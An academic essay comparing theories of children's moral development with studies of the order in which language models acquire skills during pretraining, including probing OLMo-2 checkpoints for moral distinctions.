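Turiel's theory requires that children treat the domains differently, preferably from an early age. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Judith Smetana interviewed 44 children at two preschools, aged from about two and a half to nearly five. She asked them about familiar moral offences, such as hitting and taking another child's apple, and conventional ones, such as not sitting on the rug at story time. The children considered the moral offences more serious and were more likely to say that they would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, or if they happened at home or in another school.

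Smetana and Judith Braeges tested even younger children in *The Development of Toddlers' Moral and Conventional Judgments* (1990). Children just over two did not distinguish moral from conventional offences. Shortly before their third birthday, they began to say that moral offences would be wrong elsewhere too. By about three and a half, they also distinguished the two kinds by seriousness and by whether a rule or an authority mattered. This is a small developmental order, but it may arise because some of the questions are harder than others. "Would it be wrong at another school?" is probably easier for a toddler than a question about a rule that doesn't exist.

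A single scale of badness could still explain many of these answers, since the moral offences were also the more serious ones. Marie Tisak and Turiel addressed this in 1988 by comparing a minor moral offence, stealing an eraser, with a major breach of convention, wearing pyjamas to school. Most of the schoolchildren they interviewed thought the theft was more wrong. Seriousness alone is a difficult way to explain that result, though these children were older than the ones Smetana studied.

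Moral judgments do not simply improve with age, either. For *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Development of Moral Judgments* (2017), Nucci, Turiel and Roded interviewed children and adolescents aged about eight to seventeen. Their judgments about unprovoked hitting hardly differed by age. But when asked about a character who saw a stranger drop money and kept it, the youngest and oldest mostly condemned him, while those around fourteen were more willing to say he could keep it.

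The researchers interpreted the dip at fourteen as growth, although a scale that ranked people by their verdicts would have counted it as regression. In their account, a young child sees that the money belongs to someone else. A fourteen-year-old also notices that the finder took nothing from anybody and that the owner lost the money by himself, and has trouble reconciling these facts with the owner's claim. By seventeen, most can do so. This explanation is plausible, but researchers need to check it against the reasons people gave in the interviews. Otherwise, domain theorists could count any change in verdicts as progress.

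### Whether all cultures draw the distinction

Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged the distinction in *Culture and Moral Development* (1987). They asked children and adults in Chicago and in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, about 39 kinds of conduct. Many of the Indian respondents considered it gravely wrong for a widow to eat fish, or for a son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. They did not think that agreeing to change the rule could make these acts right. Five-year-olds already shared many of the judgments of the adults around them. The researchers found few practices that people in Bhubaneswar regarded as mere convention, and they suspected that the idea of convention belongs to societies that think of social order as an agreement among individuals.

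Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the disagreement was largely about facts. Some respondents believed that a widow who ate fish would offend her husband's spirit and bring suffering on herself. Anyone who believes this puts the act in the moral domain for the usual reason, that it harms somebody. The reply explains the widow case well, but a determined theorist could find a hidden victim behind almost any rule, so testing the theory requires a case where people see no victim and still moralise.

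Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States, from richer and poorer backgrounds, about offensive but victimless acts, such as a woman privately cleaning her toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities considered these acts matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs, and how much an act bothered them predicted their judgments better than whether they thought it harmed anyone.

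A domain theorist can answer that the flag is not a moral matter. Killen and Smetana (2015) explain that researchers on moral judgment take their definition mainly from deontological philosophy, the tradition of Kant, which stresses duties and respect for persons. This answer keeps the definition but weakens the theory's link between moral subject matter and a way of judging that disregards authority and local custom. If many people judge the flag in the same way as hitting, they also apply that way of judging to matters the definition excludes.

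Cecilia Wainryb's *Moral Development in Culture* objects instead to describing whole cultures as individualist or collectivist. Concern for autonomy and for other people coexist in both Western and non-Western societies, often in the same person. Haidt's results partly support this, since elite students differed from most other participants. But the results are still a problem for anyone who expects all these groups to place the boundary of morality in the same place.

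Kelly, Stich and colleagues made the opposite challenge in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), using harmful acts that people judge rather like conventions. In one of their stories, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. Participants in their online survey were much more likely to accept the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was an accepted punishment, than if it happened today. Critics such as Paulo Sousa replied that the older setting can make the whipping look like a deserved punishment, and that domain theory is about unjust harm, not pain in general, such as the pain a dentist causes. To test this reply, researchers have to ask people whether they consider the harm unjust, then check whether authority or custom still affects the judgments of those who do.

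### Where the two theories collide

On Kohlberg's account, people separate morality from convention late, if at all, because they do not judge law and custom by independent standards until stage 5. The Chicago boys reached that stage in their mid-twenties at the earliest. But Smetana found three-year-olds making a version of this distinction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea that young children pass through a stage of moral confusion to early constructivist theories, which hold that children work out morality for themselves from their dealings with other people.

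Part of the disagreement comes from the questions the studies asked. Heinz has to choose between a law and a life, so his dilemma combines things that Smetana kept apart. A boy could know that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, and still answer "it's against the law" about Heinz because he cannot work out how to weigh laws against lives. Kohlberg may therefore have been right about when people can handle these mixed cases.

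But Kohlberg also required reasoning at each stage to be consistent across topics. If a child reasons about the Heinz dilemma only in terms of punishment, and on the same day says that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it, she has at least two ways of thinking about wrongness, and stage 1 describes only one of them. This counts against his division of morality even if she later passes through every stage in the predicted order.

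Conversely, suppose better interviews showed that preschoolers had been guessing which rules adults enforce most strictly, and that children don't distinguish morality from convention until adolescence. Turiel's theory would then lose much of its best evidence, and Kohlberg's view that the distinction develops late would be much more plausible.

### Intentions, outcomes and two processes

Piaget told children about a boy who broke fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. Children under about ten tended to say the first boy had behaved worse. But the first boy also did much more damage, so a child who cared somewhat about intentions might still have judged him more harshly.

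Fiery Cushman, Rachel Sheketoff, Sophie Wharton and Susan Carey studied the same change in *The Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (2013), which is probably the best case for using developmental order as evidence of separate parts. They told children aged four to eight about accidents, where someone means well but causes harm, and failed attempts, where someone means harm but causes none. They then asked whether the character was naughty and whether he deserved punishment.

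They found that older children relied more on intentions in answering both questions, but that this change came first in judgments of naughtiness and later in judgments of punishment. Some children already said that a clumsy boy was not naughty but still wanted him punished for the damage. Judgments of accidents also changed differently with age from judgments of failed attempts.

Cushman and his colleagues used an existing model from research on adults, in which one process judges wrongness mainly by what a person intended and another assigns punishment partly by what happened. They concluded that the first process comes to constrain the second as children develop, so a child who no longer thinks someone did wrong becomes less willing to punish them.

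The obvious rival explanation, that children just get better at understanding other minds, gives no particular reason for judgments of naughtiness to change first. If it were right, children should go from getting both questions wrong to getting both right once they grasp that the spill was an accident. Differences in memory or in the number of people involved cannot explain the gap either, because both questions are about the same boy in the same story. The observed order is therefore fairly unlikely under the rival explanation, which makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio fairly small. Kohlberg's sequence never had this advantage, because each of his later stages is also harder than the one before.

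The evidence is still not conclusive. Parents often punish children according to the results of what they did, so a child who answers the punishment question may be predicting what a parent would do. The study also compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up, so the claim that one judgment comes to constrain the other depends on a statistical analysis. A researcher could test the first objection by asking children both what the boy deserves and what his mother will do to him.

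### Which distinctions would survive without the order

If a large, careful longitudinal study found that a third of people skip stages or go back, stages 2 and 3 would be the hardest to defend as separate parts. Rest and colleagues already found that questionnaire items for the two stages form a single factor, meaning that people's ratings of them rise and fall together. The questionnaire requires the reading ability of a twelve-year-old, so the two stages might still be separate in younger children, but researchers would have to show this without relying on the sequence.

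The distinction between upholding established rules and judging them by shared ideals is more promising. Rest's group found that people who rely mainly on one schema, whichever it is, decide more easily and consistently than people who mix them. People who rely on established rules also tend to disagree with those who rely on ideals about public questions such as abortion. Political outlook could explain some of this disagreement, but neither finding depends on which schema people acquired first.

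The distinction between harm and convention would also hold if children developed in an irregular order, at least for clear cases like hitting and wearing pyjamas, because children show it when they answer two questions on the same day. The studies in Bhubaneswar and Brazil are stronger evidence against the distinction than any irregular order could be.

If children revised their judgments of naughtiness and punishment in no regular order, Cushman's two-process model would lose its developmental support but keep the adult evidence that suggested it. Suppose two drivers look down at their phones on the same road, and one of them hits a child. Many adults say the two did something about equally wrong but want a much heavier sentence for the driver who hit the child, whether they learned to judge wrongness or punishment first.

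## Reading an order of learning that arises without maturation and from shuffled data

A language model trained on shuffled text has no maturing brain and no planned sequence of lessons. If it still acquires skills in a fixed order, the later skills may build on the earlier ones. But the order alone doesn't prove this, because a network can also learn two unrelated things in a fixed order when one is more prominent in its data.

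### A network that learns strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed this with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and each layer after the first computes only weighted sums of the one before. It might learn to predict an animal's features from its name, for example that a canary has feathers.

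The training data contain patterns, which are groups of inputs and outputs that go together. The strength of a pattern, s, is how strongly its inputs and outputs correlate. To represent a pattern, the network needs a connection of size a from the inputs to the hidden layer and one of size b from the hidden layer to the outputs. The product u = ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and learning is complete when u equals s.

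The network learns by gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Here the change in a is proportional to b, and the change in b is proportional to a. If both start out small and equal, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is time and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each change. Learning is slow at first because u is small, speeds up as u grows, and slows again as u approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting value u0 to a later value u1:

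t = (τ/2s) ln[u1(s − u0) / (u0(s − u1))]

The pattern is half learned when u1 = s/2. Then u1 and s − u1 are equal and cancel, which leaves

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u0 − 1)

Suppose u0 is 0.001 and the learning rate is also 0.001, which makes τ 1,000 updates. For a pattern of strength 4, the half-way time is (1,000/8) × ln 3,999, or about 1,037 updates. For a pattern of strength 1, it is (1,000/2) × ln 999, or about 3,453 updates. Over the whole course of learning, the difference looks even more like a sequence of stages. When the network has learned 90% of the strong pattern, at about update 1,311, it has learned only 1.4% of the weak one.

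Yet the weak pattern doesn't build on the strong one. In the case Saxe and colleagues solved, the patterns don't interact, so the network would still half learn the weak pattern at update 3,453 if the strong one were missing from the data. The order of the examples can't explain the sequence either, because every update uses all of them at once. So separate components can develop in a fixed order without depending on one another or on a biological timetable.

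The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and convenient starting weights. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights, including some that did more than compute weighted sums, and the formula was still a reasonable approximation. They warned that how well it worked for the more complicated networks probably depended on the problem. Language models are far larger and more complicated than these networks, so the formula gives us a reason to expect some order in their learning, but we can't use it to predict which order.

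Children may learn in a similar way. Saxe and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks of this kind reproduced aspects of how infants' concepts develop from broad categories to narrower ones. A child might connect hitting with blame before she connects first names with rudeness, just because hitting and blame are more strongly linked in what she sees and hears.

Differences in strength also need not come from differences in frequency. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks similar to language models, in six sizes, on eight tasks that appeared equally often. At the middle level of difficulty, all six networks learned to copy, reverse, compare and sort before they learned to add. They all learned addition before modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), but the order of modular arithmetic and multiplication varied. Adding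 two numbers does not obviously require the ability to sort a list, so difficulty is a more likely explanation for much of this order than one task depending on another.

### An order shared by ten models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order of learning in full-sized language models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models acquire skills during pretraining in a stable order that is much the same across models, and that a skill combining other skills appears after them.

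To test this, they put together 91 short tasks. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string of letters, forming a plural, naming a country's capital, translating a word, working out whom a pronoun refers to and doing two-step arithmetic. The other 38 are composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave the tasks to about twenty checkpoints of each model. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. A task's onset was the first checkpoint at which a model got more than 80% of the answers right.

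For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by onset and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. They mention nine models, but their correlation table has ten, which makes 45 pairs. Copying came first. Simple pronoun questions and changes between capital and small letters also came early, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally the hardest tasks and many of the composites.

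It is therefore very unlikely that each model learns in an arbitrary order of its own. But we can infer little from this agreement about which skills depend on which, because many tasks that are next to each other in the order are unrelated. For example, a model doesn't need to form English plurals to translate "hello" into French.

Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman, who found that models acquire mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, even though the training text is shuffled. Schools tend to teach easy things first, so the orders could be similar because the same skills are easier for both models and people. Anyone who finds that a model and a child learn moral distinctions in the same order will have to consider that explanation too.

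### How the threshold affects the order

Agreement between models falls sharply if onset means reaching a set fraction of a model's own best score. The mean correlation was 0.53 with the threshold at half the best score and 0.50 with it at 80%. The lowest correlation was 0.08, between the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 model and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model. The same two models had correlated at 0.66 when onset meant reaching 80% accuracy.

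The definition of onset can change the order of learning. Suppose a model's accuracy rises steadily over the same 100 billion words, from zero to 100% on plurals and from zero to 82% on translation. With a fixed threshold of 80%, onset comes at 80 billion words for plurals and about 98 billion for translation. With a threshold of half the best score, it comes at 50 billion for both.

Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model whose best score is poor can reach half of that score without being able to do the task. This is a good reason for using them to find when a model becomes able to do something. But defenders of component models usually want to know whether one part formed before another, and for that a fixed threshold may only rank the tasks by difficulty.

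The onset of a skill also depends on how it is measured. In Billa's networks, a measure based on the probability of the correct answer passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. Two skills with onsets far apart could also rest on features that started forming at about the same time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked interpretable features inside models and found that most began to form around the same point in training, though more complex ones emerged later.

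### Composite tasks with known parts

The composite tasks are especially useful because Liu and colleagues made them by chaining simple ones, so they know each one's parts. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", one can form "running" and then capitalize it. The hypothesis predicts that each part's onset will be no later than the composite's.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion, and in 3 it emerged before both, which they call a strong inversion. They do not explain why there are 76 cases when the suite has only 38 composites.

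If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order and never tied, the composite would come first, in the middle and last about equally often, or roughly 25 times each in 76 cases. The results clearly differ from this, but the count of 54 is generous because ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and with only about twenty checkpoints for 91 tasks there must be many ties. Composites that involve spelling a word backwards mostly stayed near zero accuracy throughout training. If they are among the 54, they fit the prediction only because the models never learned them. Composites are also generally harder than their parts, so a single scale of difficulty predicts nearly the same order.

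The 22 inversions are more surprising. If doing a composite means doing its parts, the inversions must be testing errors on Brainerd's view. This may be true of the three strong inversions, which all involve giving the first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites require the first letter of a single word. A model might manage single words well before it manages sentences. The researchers knew that the composite included finding a first letter, but they tested that skill on its own in a different and possibly harder form.

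The model may also get the right answer by a different route. "BONJOUR" may have appeared in its training data often enough for the model to give it as the translation of "hello" without first producing "bonjour". Liu and colleagues cite work by Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick, who found that language models solve some composite tasks step by step and others directly. Scandura made the same point about children's multiplication. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that the dependencies are part of how they designed their tasks and may not exist inside any model.

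They could at least start from known parts and predict an order. Psychologists who argue from an order of moral development have to infer unknown parts from the order, which is much harder. Suppose 30 tasks emerge before a certain composite, and its two real parts are among them. A researcher who picks one of the 30 at random has about a 7% chance of picking a real part. She can't tell from the order alone which tasks merely happen to be easier. If she also insists that real parts always come first, she will reject some of them because of the inversions.

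For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity just before it gave correct answers. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, and the team could use these similarities to predict the curve of a composite task they had left out. The predicted curves matched the actual ones well, with average squared correlations of about 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. When the team predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose in every model, by about 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The composites seem to have something in common that their parts lack, perhaps the work of combining two steps, so a list of parts might leave it out even if every item were correct.

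### Changing the seed, the text and the architecture

A shared order could still depend on some accident of how developers trained these models. Researchers can test for this by repeating the training with one thing changed.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own seed, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the text. Statistics of the weights passed through the same sequence of phases in 48 of the 50 runs. The other two, both at the largest size, fell back to an earlier phase and ended with unusually poor scores. So even a learner without moods or illnesses sometimes goes backwards.

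Models trained from different seeds can go through similar phases and still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5, which means that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time if there are four equally popular options.

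Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different random seeds first make increasingly similar predictions, as they learn how common each word is. Their predictions then diverge sharply as the models start using context, and in the larger models slowly converge again. The models end up agreeing more on frequent words and grammatical words like "the" than on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Words such as "cruel" and "disloyal" are fairly rare adjectives, so a test of moral distinctions probably needs several seeds.

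All these runs also followed the same learning-rate schedule, in which developers raise the rate during a short warm-up and then gradually lower it. This schedule is the closest thing in a training run to maturation, since it changes how quickly the model learns regardless of what the model has learned so far. Van der Wal and colleagues noticed that changes in the models' internal representations roughly followed the schedule, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have affected their results. The schedule could explain why all the runs change fastest at about the same time, but it poorly explains why copying comes before translation, because the same learning rate applies to both.

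Separating the effects of starting weights and data order has proved difficult. The PolyPythias collection includes three runs at the 160-million-parameter size meant to vary only the data order and three meant to vary only the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released runs meant to vary the starting weights had not done so, and they trained two replacements. They then taught some models to favour a particular animal, had them generate lists of numbers, and trained other models on those lists to see whether the preference carried over. It carried over more readily between models with the same starting weights and different data orders than between models with the same data order and different starting weights, so starting weights can evidently have lasting effects.

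*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each example moved a model's weights towards their final values in 18 training runs. Literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical text relatively more later. The data were shuffled, so both kinds were available throughout and nobody had arranged this order. The paper also used the faulty runs to examine starting weights separately. Researchers need to repeat that analysis, but the main finding does not depend on it.

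In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) divided a fixed body of text into short samples and sorted these by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. They then compared models trained on each ordering with models trained on shuffled text.

Putting samples with little verb variety first helped with a few grammatical skills. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points on sentences like "what did she take?", where the object has moved to the front. It rose by 4 or 5 points on verbs that can take an object, as in "she broke the glass" but not "she appeared the glass". The gains on the "what" sentences were largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most two" by about 14 points. Sorting by age of learning made no consistent difference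 to grammar.

With all four orderings, the smallest models went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. This analysis is too coarse to show whether particular skills kept their order, because Elgaar and Amiri fixed the number of phases at five and identified them from statistics of the weights. The sorting also changed when different sources appeared, such as computer code and medical abstracts. Even the age-of-learning ordering didn't resemble a child's experience, since its early samples tended to contain code and specialised vocabulary.

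The design of the network seems to matter little to the broad course of learning. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three architectures on identical text in identical order: the transformer, the usual design for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. From the 80th update on, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more. Other transformers, trained on two different text collections, also went through similar phases. Their predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences.

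As the predictions moved closer to the longer sequences, they moved away from the shorter ones, somewhat as a new stage is supposed to replace an old one. But the order is close to what Brainerd called a measurement sequence, because you can calculate the frequencies of word pairs from the frequencies of all three-word sequences. Few people would also call word pairs and three-word sequences separate parts of language.

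| What researchers change | What they found | What it rules out | What it cannot show about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The same phases in 48 of 50 runs (van der Wal and colleagues) | That the phases are a fluke of one run | Whether every child follows one order |
| Data order | The same phases, but different amounts of time in each (Elgaar and Amiri) | That shuffled text is needed for these phases | Whether the order of teaching matters to a growing child |
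| Data mixture | A correlation of 0.87 between task orders in Amber, trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained on more code (Liu and colleagues) | That the order is peculiar to one text collection | Whether children in different cultures share an order |
| Architecture | Correlations of at least 0.93 between word predictions (Michaelov and colleagues) | That the broad course of learning is peculiar to transformers | Whether a maturing brain imposes an order of its own |

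All these models learned by gradient descent to predict text written largely by people. If they share an order of learning, it could still come from the training method, the prediction task or regularities in human writing generally.

### Claims about learners and claims about people

A training run can test a theory of moral development only if the theory applies to language models as well as humans. If a theorist claims that no learner could reason at stage 4 before stage 3, one language model that did so would refute the claim, provided that it was reasoning at stage 4 and not just repeating phrases about law and society. Another theorist might claim only that human children can't do this, because of how their brains grow or the order in which they have certain experiences. No training run could refute or confirm that claim.

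Training runs can still weaken an argument that infers dependence between concepts from the order in which children learn them. Suppose a psychologist finds that children always grasp a distinction about harm before one about custom. She gives this order a probability of 0.9 if the idea of custom builds on the idea of harm, and 0.3 if children simply meet clearer examples of harm. The likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of dependence. She then learns that networks reliably learn strong patterns before weak ones, and raises the second probability to 0.8. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the order is now hardly any evidence for dependence.

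Children's ideas about custom may still build on their ideas about harm, even though a network could have produced the same order without any such connection. To find out, a researcher would have to record what children see and hear about each subject. If children who meet unusually clear examples of custom grasp it before harm, understanding custom doesn't require understanding harm first. If they still grasp harm first, it becomes more plausible that their understanding of custom depends on it, although brain growth could also explain the order.

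## Reading the order in which moral distinctions appear during training

A network can learn one thing before another simply because the first is easier to learn. The early training of a small language model, OLMo-2 1B, shows how hard it is to rule this out for moral distinctions. Its developers released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, from the untrained network to step 36,000. Each step is one update of the weights, based on about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on all 37 checkpoints to find when the model's internal activity begins to separate moral sentences from others.

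The test sentences came in minimal pairs, which differ in a word or two. In the simplest moral pairs, one word makes the moral difference, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the contextual pairs, the act stays the same and its moral character depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, a woman lies to her parents to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him, and a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Reblitz-Richardson kept strongly loaded words such as "murder" out of these pairs. For comparison, other pairs differed in sentiment (excellent or terrible food) or in syntax (one sentence was ungrammatical).

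OLMo-2 1B processes a sentence in 16 successive layers. For each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activity over the whole sentence, trained a probe on most of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The onset was the first checkpoint where the probes' accuracy, averaged across the 16 layers, reached 0.70.

| Pairs | Typical contrast | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from single words alone |
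|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | betrayed / greeted | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | protect / humiliate | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | the finished / finished the | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

These onsets look like a developmental sequence. One could read them as evidence that the model first recognises moral words and then learns to judge acts in context, and that these are two components of morality, the second built on the first.

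### What single words can explain

The last column of the table shows results from a bag-of-words classifier, which does not use the language model and considers only which words a sentence contains, ignoring their order. It does well on the moral-word pairs, presumably because words like "betrayed" repeatedly appear on the same side, but badly on syntax, where "the finished report" and "finished the report" contain the same words.

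Onset is earlier for the sets of pairs that a bag-of-words classifier separates better. With only four sets, a random order would match this ranking one time in 24, so the match could be luck. But there is good reason to expect it, because when a single word is enough to distinguish a pair, the model only has to represent that word distinctively, whereas the other pairs require it to combine several words. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and does not treat the order of onsets as evidence that the model represents moral meaning in context.

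Suppose a psychologist thinks that recognising moral words and judging acts in context are separate components, and that the second builds on the first. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the moral words having the earlier onset. Her rival thinks the onsets only reflect how easily each distinction can be made from single words. Since the scores are 0.86 and 0.63, he also gives a probability of 0.9 to the moral words having the earlier onset. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so an earlier onset for the moral words favours neither view.

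Adding sentiment and syntax weakens her case further. Four onsets can come in 24 orders, and moral words precede context in 12 of them. Her theory has no implications for sentiment or syntax, so she has to divide her 0.9 probability evenly among those 12 orders, giving each 0.075. Her rival predicted the order that appeared, and might give it 0.6, because 0.63 and 0.59 are close enough for the last two onsets to change places. The ratio is now 0.075 ÷ 0.6, or 1 to 8 against her. She can reply that single words decide the timing but the two components are still separate. That is consistent, but she and her rival then predict the same order, so the ratio returns to 1.

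How often words occur may also matter. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that a model's internal representations of common words settle earlier than those of rare words. However, common words also tend to have different grammatical functions, and the two influences could not be separated in this study. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. A model usually had a simple internal rule for a relation once the paired names had appeared together often enough, whether that happened early or late in training. In a model with a billion weights, this took about 4,000 joint appearances on average.

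If moral associations work the same way, frequency alone could produce a sequence. Suppose "betrayed" appears alongside words of blame once in every million tokens, and some breach of custom appears alongside words of disapproval half as often. Training would reach 4,000 joint appearances for betrayal after 4 billion tokens, at about step 1,900, and for the breach of custom at about step 3,800, even though neither association would depend on the other.

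### How firm the order is

All 37 checkpoints come from a single training run. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the contextual test with four random seeds, but these changed only how the pairs were divided between training and testing the probe and, in some cases, the probe's starting weights. The repeats help to show how reliable the test is, but not whether moral distinctions would appear in the same order in another training run.

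The quiz was rather unreliable. The contextual onset came at step 4,000 in two of the four versions and at step 7,000, after the syntax onset, in the other two. The table's figure of 5,000 is the step where the average of the four curves crosses 0.70. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral words, sentiment and syntax with only one division of the pairs each, so nobody knows how far those onsets would move with a different division.

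The onsets also depend on the threshold. Accuracy on context and syntax levels off at about 0.77, so neither would have an onset at a threshold of 0.80. This ceiling may be due to the model's small size or to the method. Averaging the activity over a sentence discards much of the information about word order, which could make syntax look late even if the model learned it early. Averaging over all 16 layers may also delay the contextual onset, because that distinction is clearest in the middle layers.

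Probe accuracy also cannot reveal much about later stages, since accuracy on moral words is close to its maximum by step 4,000. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the model's activity and recorded how much it took to push accuracy below 0.60. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the overall size of the activity, which differs between layers and checkpoints, this amount barely changed, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. Without scaling, it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but that fall may reflect changes in the size of the activity rather than a reorganisation of the model's moral distinctions. So these measurements give little sign of a later stage.

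### Transfer to new kinds of sentence

Reblitz-Richardson's better evidence for contextual moral meaning doesn't depend on the order in which distinctions appear. There were four kinds of contextual pair, in which the moral difference lay in the motive, the person affected, the consequence, or the roles and circumstances. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of its contrasting words with the others. In the finished model, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.848 and was at least 0.80 whichever kind was left out. A bag-of-words classifier scored only 0.598 on the same test. The finished model's activity must therefore carry information about these sentences that is common to all four kinds and goes beyond which words they contain.

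The probe could still be detecting something simpler than moral meaning, such as how pleasant the words are. A bag of words treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, but a language model represents both as pleasant, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" as unpleasant. The bread example counts against this explanation, because "hungry" is the less pleasant word but belongs to the better act. A probe that detected only pleasantness should do badly on pairs like that one, yet accuracy was high when Reblitz-Richardson held out that kind of pair. A stricter test would use the same word on both sides. Lying to protect a hostage and lying to protect a kidnapper differ morally, although "protect" is equally pleasant in both.

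The contextual distinction also appears earlier when measured by transfer. Accuracy on the unseen kind was about 0.55 in the untrained network. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000, reached 0.78 by step 5,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. With the same 0.70 threshold, changing the test alone moves the onset from step 5,000 to step 3,000, which is now only two checkpoints after the onset for moral words.

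### Whether one foundation comes first

The moral-word pairs covered six foundations, the usual five plus liberty, so Reblitz-Richardson could also look for an order among them. At the best layer for each checkpoint, the probe for authority first reached 100% accuracy at step 1,000, those for care and fairness at step 2,000, and those for loyalty, sanctity and liberty at step 3,000.

However, each of these probes had only 16 test sentences. At step 1,000, the authority probe got all 16 right and the care probe got 14, so authority's apparent lead over care rests on two sentences. The care probe then got all 16 right at step 2,000 but only 15 at step 3,000. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the apparent order to sampling noise, which seems right. No foundation reliably comes first. This does not count against Moral Foundations Theory, which never required an order.

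Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracks how the foundations relate to each other across the same checkpoints. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity that runs from neutral to moral sentences. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between the six foundations' directions was 0.06 in the untrained network, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

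The directions were never close to merging, so the model did not begin with one moral detector and split it into six, though the results might remind a developmental psychologist of a child who first grasps a broad category and then divides it. The later fall in the cosine, from 0.34 to 0.29, is also small. An earlier version of the analysis, which did not fix the probes' random starting weights, produced a false pattern in which the cosine switched between about 0.38 and 0.28, a difference twice as large as the fall. Fixing the seed removed that pattern, but it would take several seeds and training runs to show that the fall is real. What the directions share could also be emotional charge rather than morality, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test.

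### Other studies of moral content during training

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found the five usual foundations in seven models that had only been pretrained, but it gives no evidence about order because it did not examine checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) included checkpoints. In that study, a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, continued stories about a character who was evil, sycophantic, rude or funny, and about a character with the opposite trait. The difference in the model's activity between the two sets of stories gave a direction for each trait, and adding this direction to the activity made the model's writing show more of the trait.

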